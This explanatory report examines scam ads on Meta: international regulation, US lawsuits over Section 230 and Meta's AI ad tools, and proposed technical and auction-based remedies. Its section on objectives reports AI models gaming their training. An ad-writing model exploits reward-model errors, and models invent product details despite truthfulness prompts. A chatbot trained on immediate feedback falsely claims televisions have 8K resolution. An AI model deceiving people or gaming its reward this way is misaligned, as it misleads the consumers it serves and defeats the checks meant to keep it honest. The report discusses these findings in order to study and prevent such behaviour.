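| Taiwan: Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act | Verify advertisers, remove reported scams within 24 hours | Verification since January 2025 | The scammer, and the platform too if it fails in its duties after a report | Access, removal and labels on AI likenesses |
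| Singapore: Online Criminal Harms Act | Follow government codes and orders, including advertiser checks | 2024, with an order to Meta in September 2025 | Banks and telecom companies for some phishing losses; platforms are outside that scheme | Access, detection and removal |
| EU: Digital Services Act (DSA) | Assess and reduce the risks their services create | 2023 for the largest platforms | No automatic payment, though victims can seek damages | The whole ad system, including delivery |
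| EU: payment services rules | Check that financial advertisers have authorization, remove reported fraud | Agreed in outline in November 2025, with a long transition period | Banks in some cases; a platform that ignored a report must repay the bank | Access and removal |
| UK: Online Safety Act | Prevent users from encountering fraudulent ads, remove them swiftly | After the regulator, Ofcom, completes its code | Banks, up to £85,000 for many transfers | Mainly screening and removal |
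| Australia: Scams Prevention Framework | Prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams | Passed in February 2025; applies to each industry once the government designates it | Any covered company that failed in its duties, possibly sharing the cost | Depends on each industry's code |
| US: SAFE Platforms Act | Verify advertisers before their ads run | Only where a state adopts this model bill | A verification rule alone doesn't compensate victims | Access |

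The DSA is the only one of these that expressly covers delivery optimization. It requires the largest platforms to consider how their systems for selecting and presenting ads affect the risks they create, and to change those systems where necessary. In principle, the European Commission could ask Meta to stop using clicks on scam ads to choose who sees similar ads.

In its preliminary findings against Meta, the European Commission gave examples of what the company should do, including verifying advertisers, making it easier to report scam ads in bulk, training reviewers better and exchanging warnings with banks. It also called for effective measures to detect and act on scam ads. These steps would reduce the number of scams that enter ad auctions, but none expressly concerns how Meta delivers those that remain.

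If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12 billion, roughly the first-year cost of worldwide verification implied by Meta's estimates. The Commission would only need to require checks on ads shown in the EU, which should cost much less. Verification would therefore cost Meta less than a fine near the maximum, though the actual fine could be far smaller.

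Making platforms pay victims could matter even more. Meta estimated that possible rules in Europe and Britain making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it up to $9.3 billion, more than the $7 billion a year it was earning worldwide from higher-risk scam ads.

Under the EU's payment rules, a platform repays a bank only if it knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. If ten people lose money to a fake investment ad over two days, and the platform deletes the ad an hour after the first report, it owes nothing, no matter how efficiently its software found those people.

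AI-written variants make this weakness worse. If each report covers only one ad, a scammer with a hundred versions can keep running the other ninety-nine after the platform removes one. Corrons and colleagues observed a similar problem with copied ads. A rule requiring platforms to also remove close copies would make reports much more useful.

In the United States, the nonprofit Check My Ads is campaigning for states to adopt the SAFE Platforms Act (*Check My Ads Launches Campaign Pressing Platforms to Curb Online Scams*, 2026). State laws could run into Taiwan's problem on a smaller scale. If only California required verification, Meta's software could spend an unverified scammer's budget in the other 49 states.

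Few of these rules deal with AI generation. Taiwan requires platforms to ask advertisers whether an ad shows a person's likeness made with AI, and any ad that does must disclose it. Scammers have an incentive to lie, but the platform can still face a penalty. In August 2026, the government fined Meta NT$5 million over such disclosures and another NT$5 million over its handling of scam ads, according to 三立新聞網's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Meta said it had dealt with over 99% of cases within the time limit.

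Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for changes its AI tools make to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*). Some agencies complained that the tools had added AI images and translations without their consent. Meta postponed the terms from October 30 to November 20 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta delays its AI terms to November 20*).

Such terms may protect Meta in a dispute with an honest, identifiable business that can pay, but they offer little protection against a scammer who has disappeared. They also can't by themselves take away the rights of victims, who never agreed to them as advertisers.

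## Court cases over AI-assisted scam ads

Victims who sue Meta in the United States usually have to overcome Section 230, a 1996 law that generally shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. Several have argued that the law doesn't protect Meta because its own software helped make the scam ads. Most of the rulings so far are on early requests to dismiss these suits, when judges have to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. No court has found that Meta's tools wrote any of the ads at issue.

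### What counts as helping to create an ad

Section 230 protects a service only when someone else provided the content. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, so a platform that helps create an ad can lose protection for it. In a 2008 case about Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a site helps develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially" to what makes the content illegal.

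Suppose a fake shop advertises a new television for $40. Meta would contribute to the fraud if its software added "money-back guarantee" to the ad when no such guarantee exists, but not if the software only brightened the picture.

For years, suits over scam ads mostly failed. In *Goddard v. Google* (2009), a judge applied Section 230 even though the plaintiff argued that Google's suggestions had contributed to fraudulent ads. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, regards this use of Section 230 as settled law that courts have recently begun to erode.

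*Forrest v. Meta* was the first major case to weaken platforms' legal protection over AI ad tools. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, learned in 2019 that ads were using his name and face to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. He sued in 2021, and a California state court dismissed the case the next year, mainly because of Section 230. Forrest amended his complaint, Meta moved the case to federal court, and in June 2024 Judge P. Casey Pitts refused to dismiss all of it. Forrest alleged that scammers supply only "basic material" and that Meta's software determines what the finished ads look like.

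Pitts acknowledged that Forrest "does not clearly allege how Meta's ad tools work". But Section 230 is a defence that Meta has to prove, and Pitts thought the allegations left room for a factual dispute. Goldman objects in *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads* that other judges would have made Forrest specify what Meta added. The objection seems fair, especially for the older ads. Those from 2019 predate Meta's text generator, so if Meta contributed to them, it must have done so in some other way.

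### Two rulings on the same day

On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California ruled on two suits over similar scams. In both, fraudsters posed as well-known or reputable financial experts and used WhatsApp groups to push up the price of a Chinese penny stock.

| | *Bouck v. Meta* | *Suddeth v. Meta* |
|---|---|---|
| Who sued | Investors who bought the stock | Financial professionals whose identities the scammers used |
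| What Meta allegedly did | Generated some of the ads' text and images | Amplified finished ads with its targeting software |
| Section 230 | No protection at this stage | Protection from most claims |
| Result that day | Claims for aiding fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment continued | Dismissed, with permission to amend |

The *Bouck* investors alleged that the scammers used Meta's Flexible Format, Dynamic Creative and Advantage+ Creative tools. They counted at least 86 variations of ads featuring the Bank of America strategist Savita Subramanian. Seeborg reasoned that the ads were illegal because of their false statements, and that the investors had accused Meta of generating some of those statements. He conceded that the tools would not have produced this language "without the inspiration from the scammers", but called it "still the creation of Meta", according to extracts in The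 Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*.

The 86 variations are weak evidence that AI wrote anything. A scammer who uploads three pictures, six headlines and five blocks of text can get 90 combinations from Dynamic Creative without any AI-generated text. Seeborg also relied on the Reuters test in which Advantage+ generated text promising a "proven system", but that test took place almost ten months after the stock in *Bouck* collapsed. The test makes the investors' account plausible, which is all they needed at that stage, though it doesn't establish what the tool wrote for these scammers.

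In their complaint, the *Suddeth* plaintiffs said that scammers "uploaded creative assets" and chose an objective that sent people who tapped an ad straight to WhatsApp. Meta then used machine learning to deliver and optimize the ads. The plaintiffs argued that amplifying a false message also develops it, by making it more visible and effective.

Seeborg rejected this theory in the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He accepted that Meta's tools "may well have played a role" in the fraud's success, but called the theory "nothing more than an averment of facilitation". He relied on two Ninth Circuit decisions. One protected a discussion site that connected a man with a drug dealer, and the other protected the dating app Grindr after men assaulted an underage boy they had met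 through it. In both, the Ninth Circuit treated the features that connected people as neutral tools for other people's content.

### Whether generation and delivery can be separated

Under these rulings, Meta can be liable for a false sentence its software writes, but not for finding the people most likely to believe a scammer's false sentence. This distinction is clear when a scammer uploads a finished video and Meta only shows it to people, but much less clear when software chooses among versions of an ad.

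Dynamic Creative can assemble a different version of an ad for each viewer. Showing one person Subramanian's face and another Kevin O'Leary's affects both what the ad looks like and who sees which claim. In *Bouck*, Seeborg read *Forrest* as holding that optimizing an ad's appearance to increase engagement was enough to lose protection. In *Suddeth*, he found that software that optimized delivery for engagement was protected. A system that picks each person's version from the scammer's own material could fall under either ruling.

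Combining the steps also makes it hard to decide how much Meta would owe. Suppose a scammer's own text would bring in 100 victims, but Meta's model adds a false promise and the ad brings in 150. A court could hold Meta liable for all 150 losses, because each victim saw the false promise, or only for the extra 50. If Meta's delivery software found most of those people, the court would also have to separate a protected cause from an unprotected one.

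The complaint in *Irving et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* combines the two steps, alleging that Meta creates ads for particular groups, based on characteristics such as age and income, and optimizes the ads so that those groups respond. The case could have tested the distinction, but it ended on other grounds.

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a text generator works the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers, so it should also count as neutral under the logic of *Suddeth*. That argument works for a tool that only rephrases. If a scammer writes "earn 10% a week" and the model returns "make 10% every week", the fraud is entirely the scammer's. The argument is weaker when the model adds a claim of its own, because a neutral delivery tool doesn't supply new false statements.

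Baran and colleagues also point out that Seeborg described the generated language as Meta's own creation, when he needed to say only that Meta might have contributed to the ads. A plaintiff who sues a contributor for aiding a fraud generally has to prove knowledge or intent, but one who sues the creator of a false ad may not have to. Federal false advertising law, for example, doesn't require intent. If other courts adopt Seeborg's wording, a platform could be directly liable for a false claim that nobody at the company saw.

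Goldman thinks the idea of "neutral tools" is incoherent, because no tool is neutral and courts have used the phrase since *Roommates.com* without defining it. A definition might help, but the two rulings would still protect Meta where the evidence that it amplifies scams is stronger. That evidence, such as the ads that moved to other countries when Taiwan blocked them, concerns ad delivery rather than generation, and Seeborg's reading of Section 230 protects delivery. His reading gives Meta a reason to make its ad-writing tool more cautious but little reason to change how it delivers ads.

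The *Bouck* investors also brought a discrimination claim over ad targeting under California's Unruh Act, which guarantees people equal access to businesses. They argued that Meta's tools had targeted them with ads featuring celebrities and investors of their own race or national origin. Seeborg dismissed the claim because the investors had been included in the ads' audience rather than excluded from it.

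### What an automated reviewer knows

Besides getting past Section 230, the investors had to show that Meta aided a fraud under California law. That required showing that Meta knew about the particular fraud, since general knowledge that scammers use Facebook isn't enough.

Seeborg said that passing an ad through routine review would usually not prove such knowledge either. He made an exception because these ads were "facially ridiculous". One promised daily returns of at least 30%, a rate at which $1,000 would grow to nearly $13,800 in ten days. Meta replied that its review relies heavily on software, which may miss violations. Seeborg found this "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use software. He added that Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a scammer asked Advantage+ for an ad with a celebrity, a secret chat room and enormous profits.

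In *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman calls this treatment superficial. He thinks Seeborg had to decide when a machine "knows" something but didn't seriously examine the question. Seeborg might instead have meant that using software was willful blindness, a deliberate choice not to find out. Goldman says that idea also needs careful argument, since companies now routinely scan material without a person involved.

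Tushnet adds that the reasoning penalises a company for having automated review instead of none. She also expects difficulty for the investors, who would normally have to show that they reasonably relied on the ads. That would be hard to show if nobody at Meta could have taken the ads seriously. One possible answer is that an offer can look absurd to most people and still convince the few people an ad delivery system targets.

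Goldman and Tushnet are right that processing a sentence isn't the same as understanding that it is false. Asking the model wouldn't settle the matter, because models in the experiments by Wei and colleagues often classed their own fabrications as true. Looking at what the software recorded and what Meta had instructed it to do next would be more useful.

Seeborg's reasoning does not distinguish between a high fraud rating and a low one. If Meta's systems rated the Subramanian advertiser as 90% likely to be a fraudster and Meta's rules let its ads run anyway, Meta had chosen in advance to accept that risk, and a jury might reasonably call that knowledge. If the systems rated the advertiser at 5%, they missed an obvious scam, which looks more like negligence, a claim that doesn't require knowledge.

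Scammers used the name and image of the politician Mike Huckabee in ads for CBD, a cannabis product he had long opposed. On June 23, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived his suit against Meta, mainly because one ad linked to a fake Fox News page. The Arkansas law he sued under is easier to satisfy than the standard in *Bouck* because it requires only awareness of facts that make a violation apparent.

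Goldman, in *Scammy Ad Lawsuits Keep Vexing the Courts*, asks how Meta was supposed to know that the Fox News page was fake, given that advertisers can show different pages to different people. This is a problem when pages change after review, but software can compare a page's web address with the real Fox News address without Meta having to understand the article.

### How the argument that beat Section 230 ended the case

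On June 11, 2026, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 (SLUSA). Congress passed the law to stop investors from suing under state law to avoid the strict federal rules for securities class actions. It bars large class actions based on state law that allege deception in connection with buying or selling certain securities, mainly those listed on national exchanges.

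The parties disputed only the connection. The stock, China Liberal Education Holdings, rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week in January 2025, then fell to 15 cents when the market learned that insiders in the scheme had 240 million shares to sell. An investor who put in $10,000 at $7.90 had about $190 left. The investors pointed out that the ads never mentioned the stock and only led them into chat groups.

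Seeborg answered that the fake endorsements led to the purchases by making the groups look legitimate. In the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he wrote that the investors were trying to "have it both ways". If the false statements mattered to their decision to buy, the case belonged under federal securities law and SLUSA barred the suit, but if they didn't matter, Meta hadn't caused the loss.

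Another judge followed this reasoning on July 17 in *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*, which concerned two other Chinese stocks. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports alleged losses of nearly $30 million in those two cases.

Seeborg left the *Bouck* investors free to refile under federal securities law. Goldman doubts they will, because such claims are hard to plead and holding Meta liable would be difficult or impossible. In September, MediaPost still described the case as thrown out and did not mention a new complaint.

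SLUSA does not stop most other scam-ad suits. It doesn't cover a buyer whose television never arrived, and an investor with a large loss could still sue alone under state law. The dismissals came before any court had examined whether Meta's tools wrote the penny-stock ads.

*Suddeth* has also moved away from the question of amplification. The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs amended their complaint to drop their claims about the ads, and that they now concede the impersonation happened only in WhatsApp chats. Meta calls that concession "fatal" because it doesn't write users' private messages and the chats are encrypted.

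The change also shows why an early ruling is not a finding of fact. In March, Seeborg had to assume that scammers ran ads with John Suddeth's name and photograph, but by the summer Suddeth's side no longer claimed this. At a hearing on August 6, the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. He does not seem to have ruled on the amended complaint by early December.

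### Missing records in *Forrest*

*Forrest* has gone further than the penny-stock cases, and it has run into a problem with evidence. To show what Meta's software contributed, Forrest needs to know which changes appeared in the ads people saw. Meta had some data on the changes its tools prepared for each ad but had not kept complete records of the final versions.

On August 10, 2026, Judge Pitts ruled that Meta should have preserved that data from 2019, or from whenever it became available. Meta said it needed two years to discover that the data existed. Pitts called this "simply not credible", according to The Standard, and described Meta's conduct as gross negligence, though he did not find that it intended to cause harm. Cyber Daily quotes his conclusion that Meta could have kept the final versions "but chose not to do so".

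As a remedy, Pitts ordered that where complete delivery data is missing, the court will assume that every optimization Meta's tools created for an ad appeared in a version that ran. Meta also can't argue that Forrest failed to prove something that the lost data might have shown. If jurors decide that Meta meant to deprive him of it, they may infer that the data would have hurt Meta's case.

This is a penalty for losing evidence, not a finding about how the ads were made. If Meta's tools cropped a picture of Forrest, the court will assume that the cropped version ran. But cropping doesn't make a fake endorsement any more false, so he still has to connect Meta's changes to what made the ads illegal.

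Meta has to wait until the trial court has finished before it can ask a higher court to settle the Section 230 question. Also on August 10, in a case about social media design, the Ninth Circuit held that it had no jurisdiction over earlier appeals of this kind, as EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains. Goldman told American Banker that he considers *Forrest* and the March ruling in *Bouck* outliers, and that the Ninth Circuit keeps rejecting attempts to get around Section 230 by pointing to algorithms.

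### Newer suits and other theories of harm

The suits that followed rely less on who wrote a particular ad. Several focus on what Meta told the public or promised its users.

| Suit | Alleged harm | Meta's defence | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dassanayake* (federal court, San Francisco) | Users lost money or cryptocurrency after scam ads led them to WhatsApp | Probably Section 230, as in *Bouck* | Filed September 2026; no ruling reported |
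| Consumer Federation of America (Washington, DC) | Meta misled consumers about safety | Its terms of service prevent the suit | Motion to dismiss filed June 2026; no ruling reported |
| Santa Clara County (California state court) | Scam ads defrauded residents and hurt honest businesses | Probably Section 230 | Filed May 11, 2026; no ruling reported |
| Rhode Island (state court) | Meta exposed consumers to fraud while claiming to prevent it | Probably Section 230 | Filed October 22, 2026; no ruling reported |

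*Dassanayake* is the closest successor to *Bouck*. Its three plaintiffs say that scammers showed them invented balances and then refused withdrawals. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* reports their claim that Meta's AI tools made scam ads more effective by "generating hundreds of variations" optimized for vulnerable users. That claim combines generation, selection and delivery. SLUSA is less likely to end the case before a judge considers all three together, because the plaintiffs say they sent money or cryptocurrency to scammers' wallets rather than buying a listed stock.

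Santa Clara County is asking a court to make Meta stop some of its ad practices, return money to consumers and pay penalties. Its *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026) alleges that Meta actively helps create, optimize and target scam ads, which follows the theory that initially succeeded in *Bouck*. Santa Clara County Counsel (2026) also accuses Meta of depriving honest small businesses of fair access to consumers.

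Scam ads can harm a business even when it wins the auction. In the earlier example of a penalty bid, the shop beats the scam but pays 90 cents a click because the scam is the next-highest bidder. If the next honest ad scored $5 per 1,000 views instead of the scam's $9, the shop would pay only 50 cents. The losing scam ad costs the shop an extra $4 for every 1,000 views. To calculate such losses, a court would need Meta's auction records, but it wouldn't need to know whether AI wrote the ad.

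Rhode Island is the first state to sue Meta over scam ads, though the US Virgin Islands, a territory, did so earlier. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta helped scammers design, target and optimize ads while telling the public that it worked hard to stop them. The state is seeking penalties and a court order under its deceptive trade practices law, so it may not have to trace each victim's loss to a particular ad, as private plaintiffs usually do.

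Suing Meta over its own statements might avoid Section 230, but isn't certain to. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs also accused Meta of misrepresenting how safe its platforms were. Seeborg treated this as a claim that Meta failed to warn users about other people's scams, and held that Section 230 barred it. A state would probably have a better chance if it identified a specific false statement that Meta made about its own enforcement. State courts don't have to follow Seeborg's reading.

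Meta's defence against the Consumer Federation of America relies on the terms users accept when they join. Winters (2026), in *Meta's Response to CFA's Lawsuit*, says Meta argues that those terms prevent the federation from suing in the local court in Washington or over how Meta described its safety to consumers. Winters writes for the federation, so this is an opponent's summary.

Plaintiffs have used the same terms against Meta. In *Calise v. Meta*, users argued that Meta broke a promise to "take appropriate action" against harmful content. *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a court let the claim continue, partly because of allegations that Meta told employees to ignore known scam accounts. Judge Seeborg ruled the opposite way in *Bouck* and *Suddeth*, reading Meta's terms as statements of aims,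 not binding promises.

Six consumer groups backed the *Calise* users in an August 2026 brief, according to NCLC (2026), one of the groups. If their argument succeeds, it could also apply to scam ads written entirely by people, because the claim depends on what Meta promised to do about scams. But Meta writes the terms and could remove that promise, so the promise would be a fragile basis for liability.

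## Objectives and auctions that would not reward deception

The threat of damages may give a platform a reason to carry fewer scam ads, but its engineers still need to know what to change. They could change how the software writes ads, which responses it learns from, how the auction ranks ads, when the platform blocks an advertiser and how it delivers suspicious ads. Apart from Meta's tests of penalty bids and advertiser verification, most of the evidence on these changes comes from theory, simulations and small experiments.

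### Checking claims before an ad runs

A claim checker splits an ad into statements and compares each one with facts the advertiser has documented, such as a product listing, a delivery policy or a licence. If a television shop's policy lists a $15 delivery charge, the checker rejects "free delivery". It would also have rejected the "proven system" that Meta's tool added to Horwitz's test ad, unless he had supplied records of the returns.

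AdLlama, the model that Jiang and colleagues trained on clicks, takes the advertiser's original text as its input. A checker would need more than that, because a single line about cheap televisions says nothing about delivery. With a catalogue to check against, Meta could add a truth term to AdLlama's training goal:

**maximize: reward(x, y) − β × divergence − α × length(y) − λ × unsupported claims in y**

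In the earlier example, inventing free delivery raised the reward by 0.4 and the existing penalties by 0.1, so any λ above 0.3 would make the invention a net loss. But if a bolder promise raised the reward by two points, training would still favour it unless λ were much larger. A hard constraint would avoid this by discarding every variant that contains an unsupported claim, regardless of its predicted clicks. It would also discard true claims that the advertiser never documented, though an honest shop could fix that by adding the missing fact.

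El and Zou tried the simpler approach of instructing the model to be truthful, but the trained models still invented details. Training changes the model itself, so if pitches with invented details win more sales, the model becomes more likely to invent them even when the prompt tells it to be truthful.

A checker can fail in a similar way once its verdict counts towards the reward. Over many rounds of training, a model may find misleading phrasings that pass the check, such as "silicone-soft feel" for a plastic watch case. AdLlama learned to exploit errors in its reward model, and a checker also makes errors. The risk is probably greatest when similar models write and check the ads, since the models that Wei and colleagues trained often classed their own made-up claims as true.

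Selecting ads by clicks makes a checker's mistakes matter more. Suppose a model writes 100 variants, 20 of them with a false claim, and the false ones have click rates one standard deviation higher on average. Without a checker, the most-clicked variant is false about 74% of the time. A checker that catches 18 of the 20 leaves two false variants among 82, or 2.4%, but one of those two is still the most clicked about 18% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the chance that the most-clicked variant is false falls by only about three quarters, even though the checker catches 90% of the false variants.

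The platform can limit this by keeping a second checker out of training and having people review the winning variants. Reviewing a random sample of drafts would make the system's ads look more accurate than they are, because undetected false claims are concentrated among the winners.

Some exaggeration is too vague to check. In El and Zou's example, the product description could show that "silicone" was invented, but no document can refute "high-quality materials". A fake shop could also pass the check easily by advertising a $40 television that matches its documents but that it never intends to send. Claim checking would therefore be most useful for keeping honest shops' ads accurate and stopping a platform's own model from adding false promises. It would do much less against a scammer who writes a consistent story.

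Platforms could also withhold AI-generated ad variants from accounts they consider high-risk. Meta already estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster, so this would require no new detection system. It would probably do little to reduce fraud, mainly because scammers can quickly get text from another company's model. But Meta's tool would no longer improve their ads, and an honest shop wrongly flagged as high-risk could still run ads it wrote itself.

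### Learning from refunds and complaints

The software could also learn from what happens after the sale, such as refunds, complaints, confirmed fraud and chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a card payment. Suppose a real shop's ad brings 100 sales and two chargebacks, while a fake shop's ad brings 120 sales and 40 chargebacks. If only sales count, the fake shop scores higher. If each chargeback subtracts five from the score, the real shop scores 90 and the fake shop scores −80.

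Chargebacks are rare and arrive weeks after a purchase, when the scammer may have moved to a new account. At a 1% click rate, a million views bring 10,000 clicks. If one visitor in twenty buys and 2% of buyers dispute the payment, those clicks lead to ten disputes. An ad variant with 10,000 views would average 0.1 disputes, far too few to compare it with another variant.

A platform could avoid both problems by pooling old disputes from many advertisers and training a model to predict disputes from information available on an ad's first day, such as the wording, the website and the age of the account. Predicted disputes would count against a new ad immediately. Scammers would adapt, so the platform would have to keep retraining the model on new outcomes.

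Victims who never report are a harder problem. Suppose a fake shop and a fake investment club each cheat 100 people. Thirty of the shop's customers dispute the payment within two months, but only five of the club's members complain, because its app still shows them a profit. Software that learns from complaints would rank the club's ads above the shop's, even if the club took far more from each person. Over time, such a system could favour the scams that victims are slowest to notice.

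The platform could partly correct for this by contacting a random sample of people several months after they responded to each kind of ad and asking what happened. This would let it estimate how many victims don't report the fraud, but it would miss those who still believe they are making money. Banks could help identify these victims by telling the platform which receiving accounts they had since closed for fraud.

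### Judging a model in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to use later outcomes without waiting for them. They trained small language models as chatbots to advise shoppers in a simulated store, with a larger model playing the shopper. The chatbot could see every product's features, while the shopper had to ask about them. The larger model then decided whether to buy and compared the service it got in different conversations.

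In one version of the training, the simulated shopper judged the chatbot right after the conversation, while in the other, the shopper first learned whether the product met the requirement. The model that simulated this outcome did not use what the chatbot had told the shopper, so a more persuasive answer could not improve the outcome.

During training with immediate feedback, the ratings rose while the benefit to shoppers fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the shopper that none of the options had it.

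Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. The benefit score is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
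| Average benefit score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were as happy with the misleading chatbot as with the honest one. A platform that counts clicks or purchases also measures customers' responses before they learn the outcome. The study used only ten scenarios and prewritten chatbot answers, but the gap in regret is too large to attribute to chance.

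It is less clear that the method would work against scam ads. Liang and colleagues' simulator had a correct table of each product's features, but an ad platform would have only the information the seller provides. Simulated hindsight could penalise a false claim that a television is 8K if an honest shop's catalogue is accurate. But if a fake shop lists a television that doesn't exist, the simulated customer would still receive it and be satisfied. Simulation could therefore reduce exaggeration by real businesses, but a platform needs the outcomes of real purchases to learn which businesses are fake.

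### Subtracting expected harm from the auction score

Even if scam ads get plenty of clicks, the auction need not let them win. The charge for harm to users that Abrams and Schwarz proposed could be set at the amount an ad is likely to cost its victims:

**adjusted score = score − clicks × chance of fraud × share of clickers defrauded × average loss**

The scam in the earlier auction scores $22.50 and gets 15 clicks per 1,000 views. Suppose the platform estimates a 60% chance that the ad is fraudulent and expects a fraudulent ad to defraud 0.5% of the people who click. The expected number of victims is then 15 × 0.6 × 0.005 = 0.045 per 1,000 views, or about one per 22,000 views.

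If the average victim loses $200, the expected harm is $9 and the scam's score falls to $13.50, which still beats the honest ad's $10. If the average loss is $500, the expected harm is $22.50 and the scam's score falls to zero. The honest ad wins once the average loss exceeds about $278.

This harm charge works better than a percentage penalty when the software predicts clicks separately for each user. Among the most susceptible tenth of users, the scam would still win the auction if only 40% of its bid counted. At an average loss of $500, the harm charge cancels the scam's entire $45 score among these users, because twice as many clicks mean twice as many expected victims. If they are also more likely to pay after clicking, the charge should be even higher.

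Penalty bids reduced scam reports in Meta's tests, but another weakness is that Meta keeps the surcharge. A harm charge has the same flaw unless the money goes elsewhere. When the average loss is $200, the winning scam has to pay $19 per 1,000 views to match the honest ad after the $9 deduction, instead of the $10 it would pay without the charge. If the platform keeps the extra $9, it earns more when it suspects the winning ad is a scam than when it doesn't. Paying the $9 into a fund for victims would remove that gain, and if the estimates are right, the fund would receive as much as the victims lose.

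The charge depends on the size of losses as well as the estimated chance of fraud, so it can fall heavily on honest firms in risky trades. Suppose victims of fake investment ads lose $10,000 on average. With the same 15 clicks and 0.5% of clickers defrauded, an investment ad with only a 1% chance of being fraudulent would face a charge of $7.50 per 1,000 views. An honest adviser would pay this because of other people's fraud, though confirming the adviser's licence would lower the estimated chance of fraud and therefore the charge.

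Some people will also object to putting any price on fraud. They are right about ads that are almost certainly scams, which the platform should block. A charge makes more sense for the many ads that are merely doubtful.

### Letting advertisers price their own harm

The platform will often estimate harm poorly, but the advertiser usually knows whether an ad is a scam. In *Audited Auctions*, Parker, Maayan and colleagues (2026) prove that an auction can use that knowledge. In their model, an ad is worth v to the advertiser and has an effect e on everyone else, which is negative if the ad does harm. After the ad runs, an auditor measures the effect and charges the winner for any harm. The winner receives a payment if the ad benefits others.

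The auction is a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, in which winners pay according to the bids they displaced. Advertisers do best by bidding what a win is worth to them. An advertiser who expects to pay for the harm an ad causes therefore bids v + e, where v is the slot's value to the advertiser and e is the ad's effect on everyone else, which is negative if the ad does harm. If a slot is worth $22.50 to a scammer and he expects a $22.50 charge for the harm, he has no reason to bid. The highest bidder is then the one whose ad does the most good overall.

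The proof depends on accurate audits, and Parker and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong without them. One advertiser values a slot at 1, and its ad benefits others by 1. A second values the slot at 2, and its ad harms others by 3. Auditors check one winner in ten and penalize 50% of the harmful ads they check, but also 40% of the beneficial ones.

A penalty above 25 drives out the good advertiser because its expected cost then exceeds the value of the slot. The harmful advertiser stays until the penalty passes 40, which is 20 times the value of its slot. A system like this would hurt small firms with slim margins first.

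Penalties drive out the better advertiser first if the ratio of the worse advertiser's value to the better one's is greater than the ratio of their penalty rates. In the earlier television example, a click is worth $2 to the fake shop and $1 to the real one, so auditors would have to penalize fake shops more than twice as often as real ones to drive out the fake shop first. They should be able to do that for outright fraud, where they can check whether parcels arrived. If auditors penalized 50% of the scammers and 1% of the honest shops they checked, a penalty of 40 would cost an honest shop that values its slot at 1 only 0.04 on average.

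Parker and colleagues also simulated their auctions with about 11,800 posts from X. They used engagement to estimate what each post was worth and users' fact-checking notes to estimate its harm. Scaling the results up to political ads on one large platform, they estimated gains of $1 million to $10 million a month, a figure they call illustrative. The simulation is weak evidence about fraud because many of the posts were probably not ads, and a misleading post may not cost anyone money.

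A more basic difficulty is collecting the penalty. A scammer who has closed his account and moved the money won't pay, and if he knows that in advance, he'll ignore the penalty when he bids. Subtracting the platform's own estimate before the auction avoids this, even if the estimate is crude. Otherwise the platform needs to hold some of the advertiser's money.

### Different thresholds for holding, blocking and banning

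The earlier formula for banning advertisers also applies to milder steps. A platform should act when the chance of fraud exceeds B / (B + H), where B is the cost of the step to an honest advertiser and H is the harm of letting a fraudulent one run ads. The threshold should be lower for a day's delay than for a permanent ban because a delay costs an honest shop far less.

Suppose an honest shop makes $500 a week from its ads. A scam ad gets 100,000 views and 1,500 clicks a week, and 0.5% of the people who click are defrauded of $500 each. That is 7.5 victims and $3,750 in losses a week. Suppose also that a banned scammer returns with a new account after a week, so even a permanent ban prevents only one week of harm.

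| Action | Cost to an honest shop (B) | Harm prevented if the ad is a scam (H) | Act when the chance of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the ad for a day while a person checks it | $71 | $3,750 | 1.9% |
| Block the ad for a week | $500 | $3,750 | 12% |
| Ban the shop, which loses a year's profit | $26,000 | $3,750 | 87% |

On these made-up numbers, a threshold near Meta's 95% is not absurd for a permanent ban without a working appeal, but it is far too high for deciding whether a doubtful ad may keep running during review. For the agency accounts it protects, Meta leaves flagged ads up during review, which is the opposite of the recommendation in the first row.

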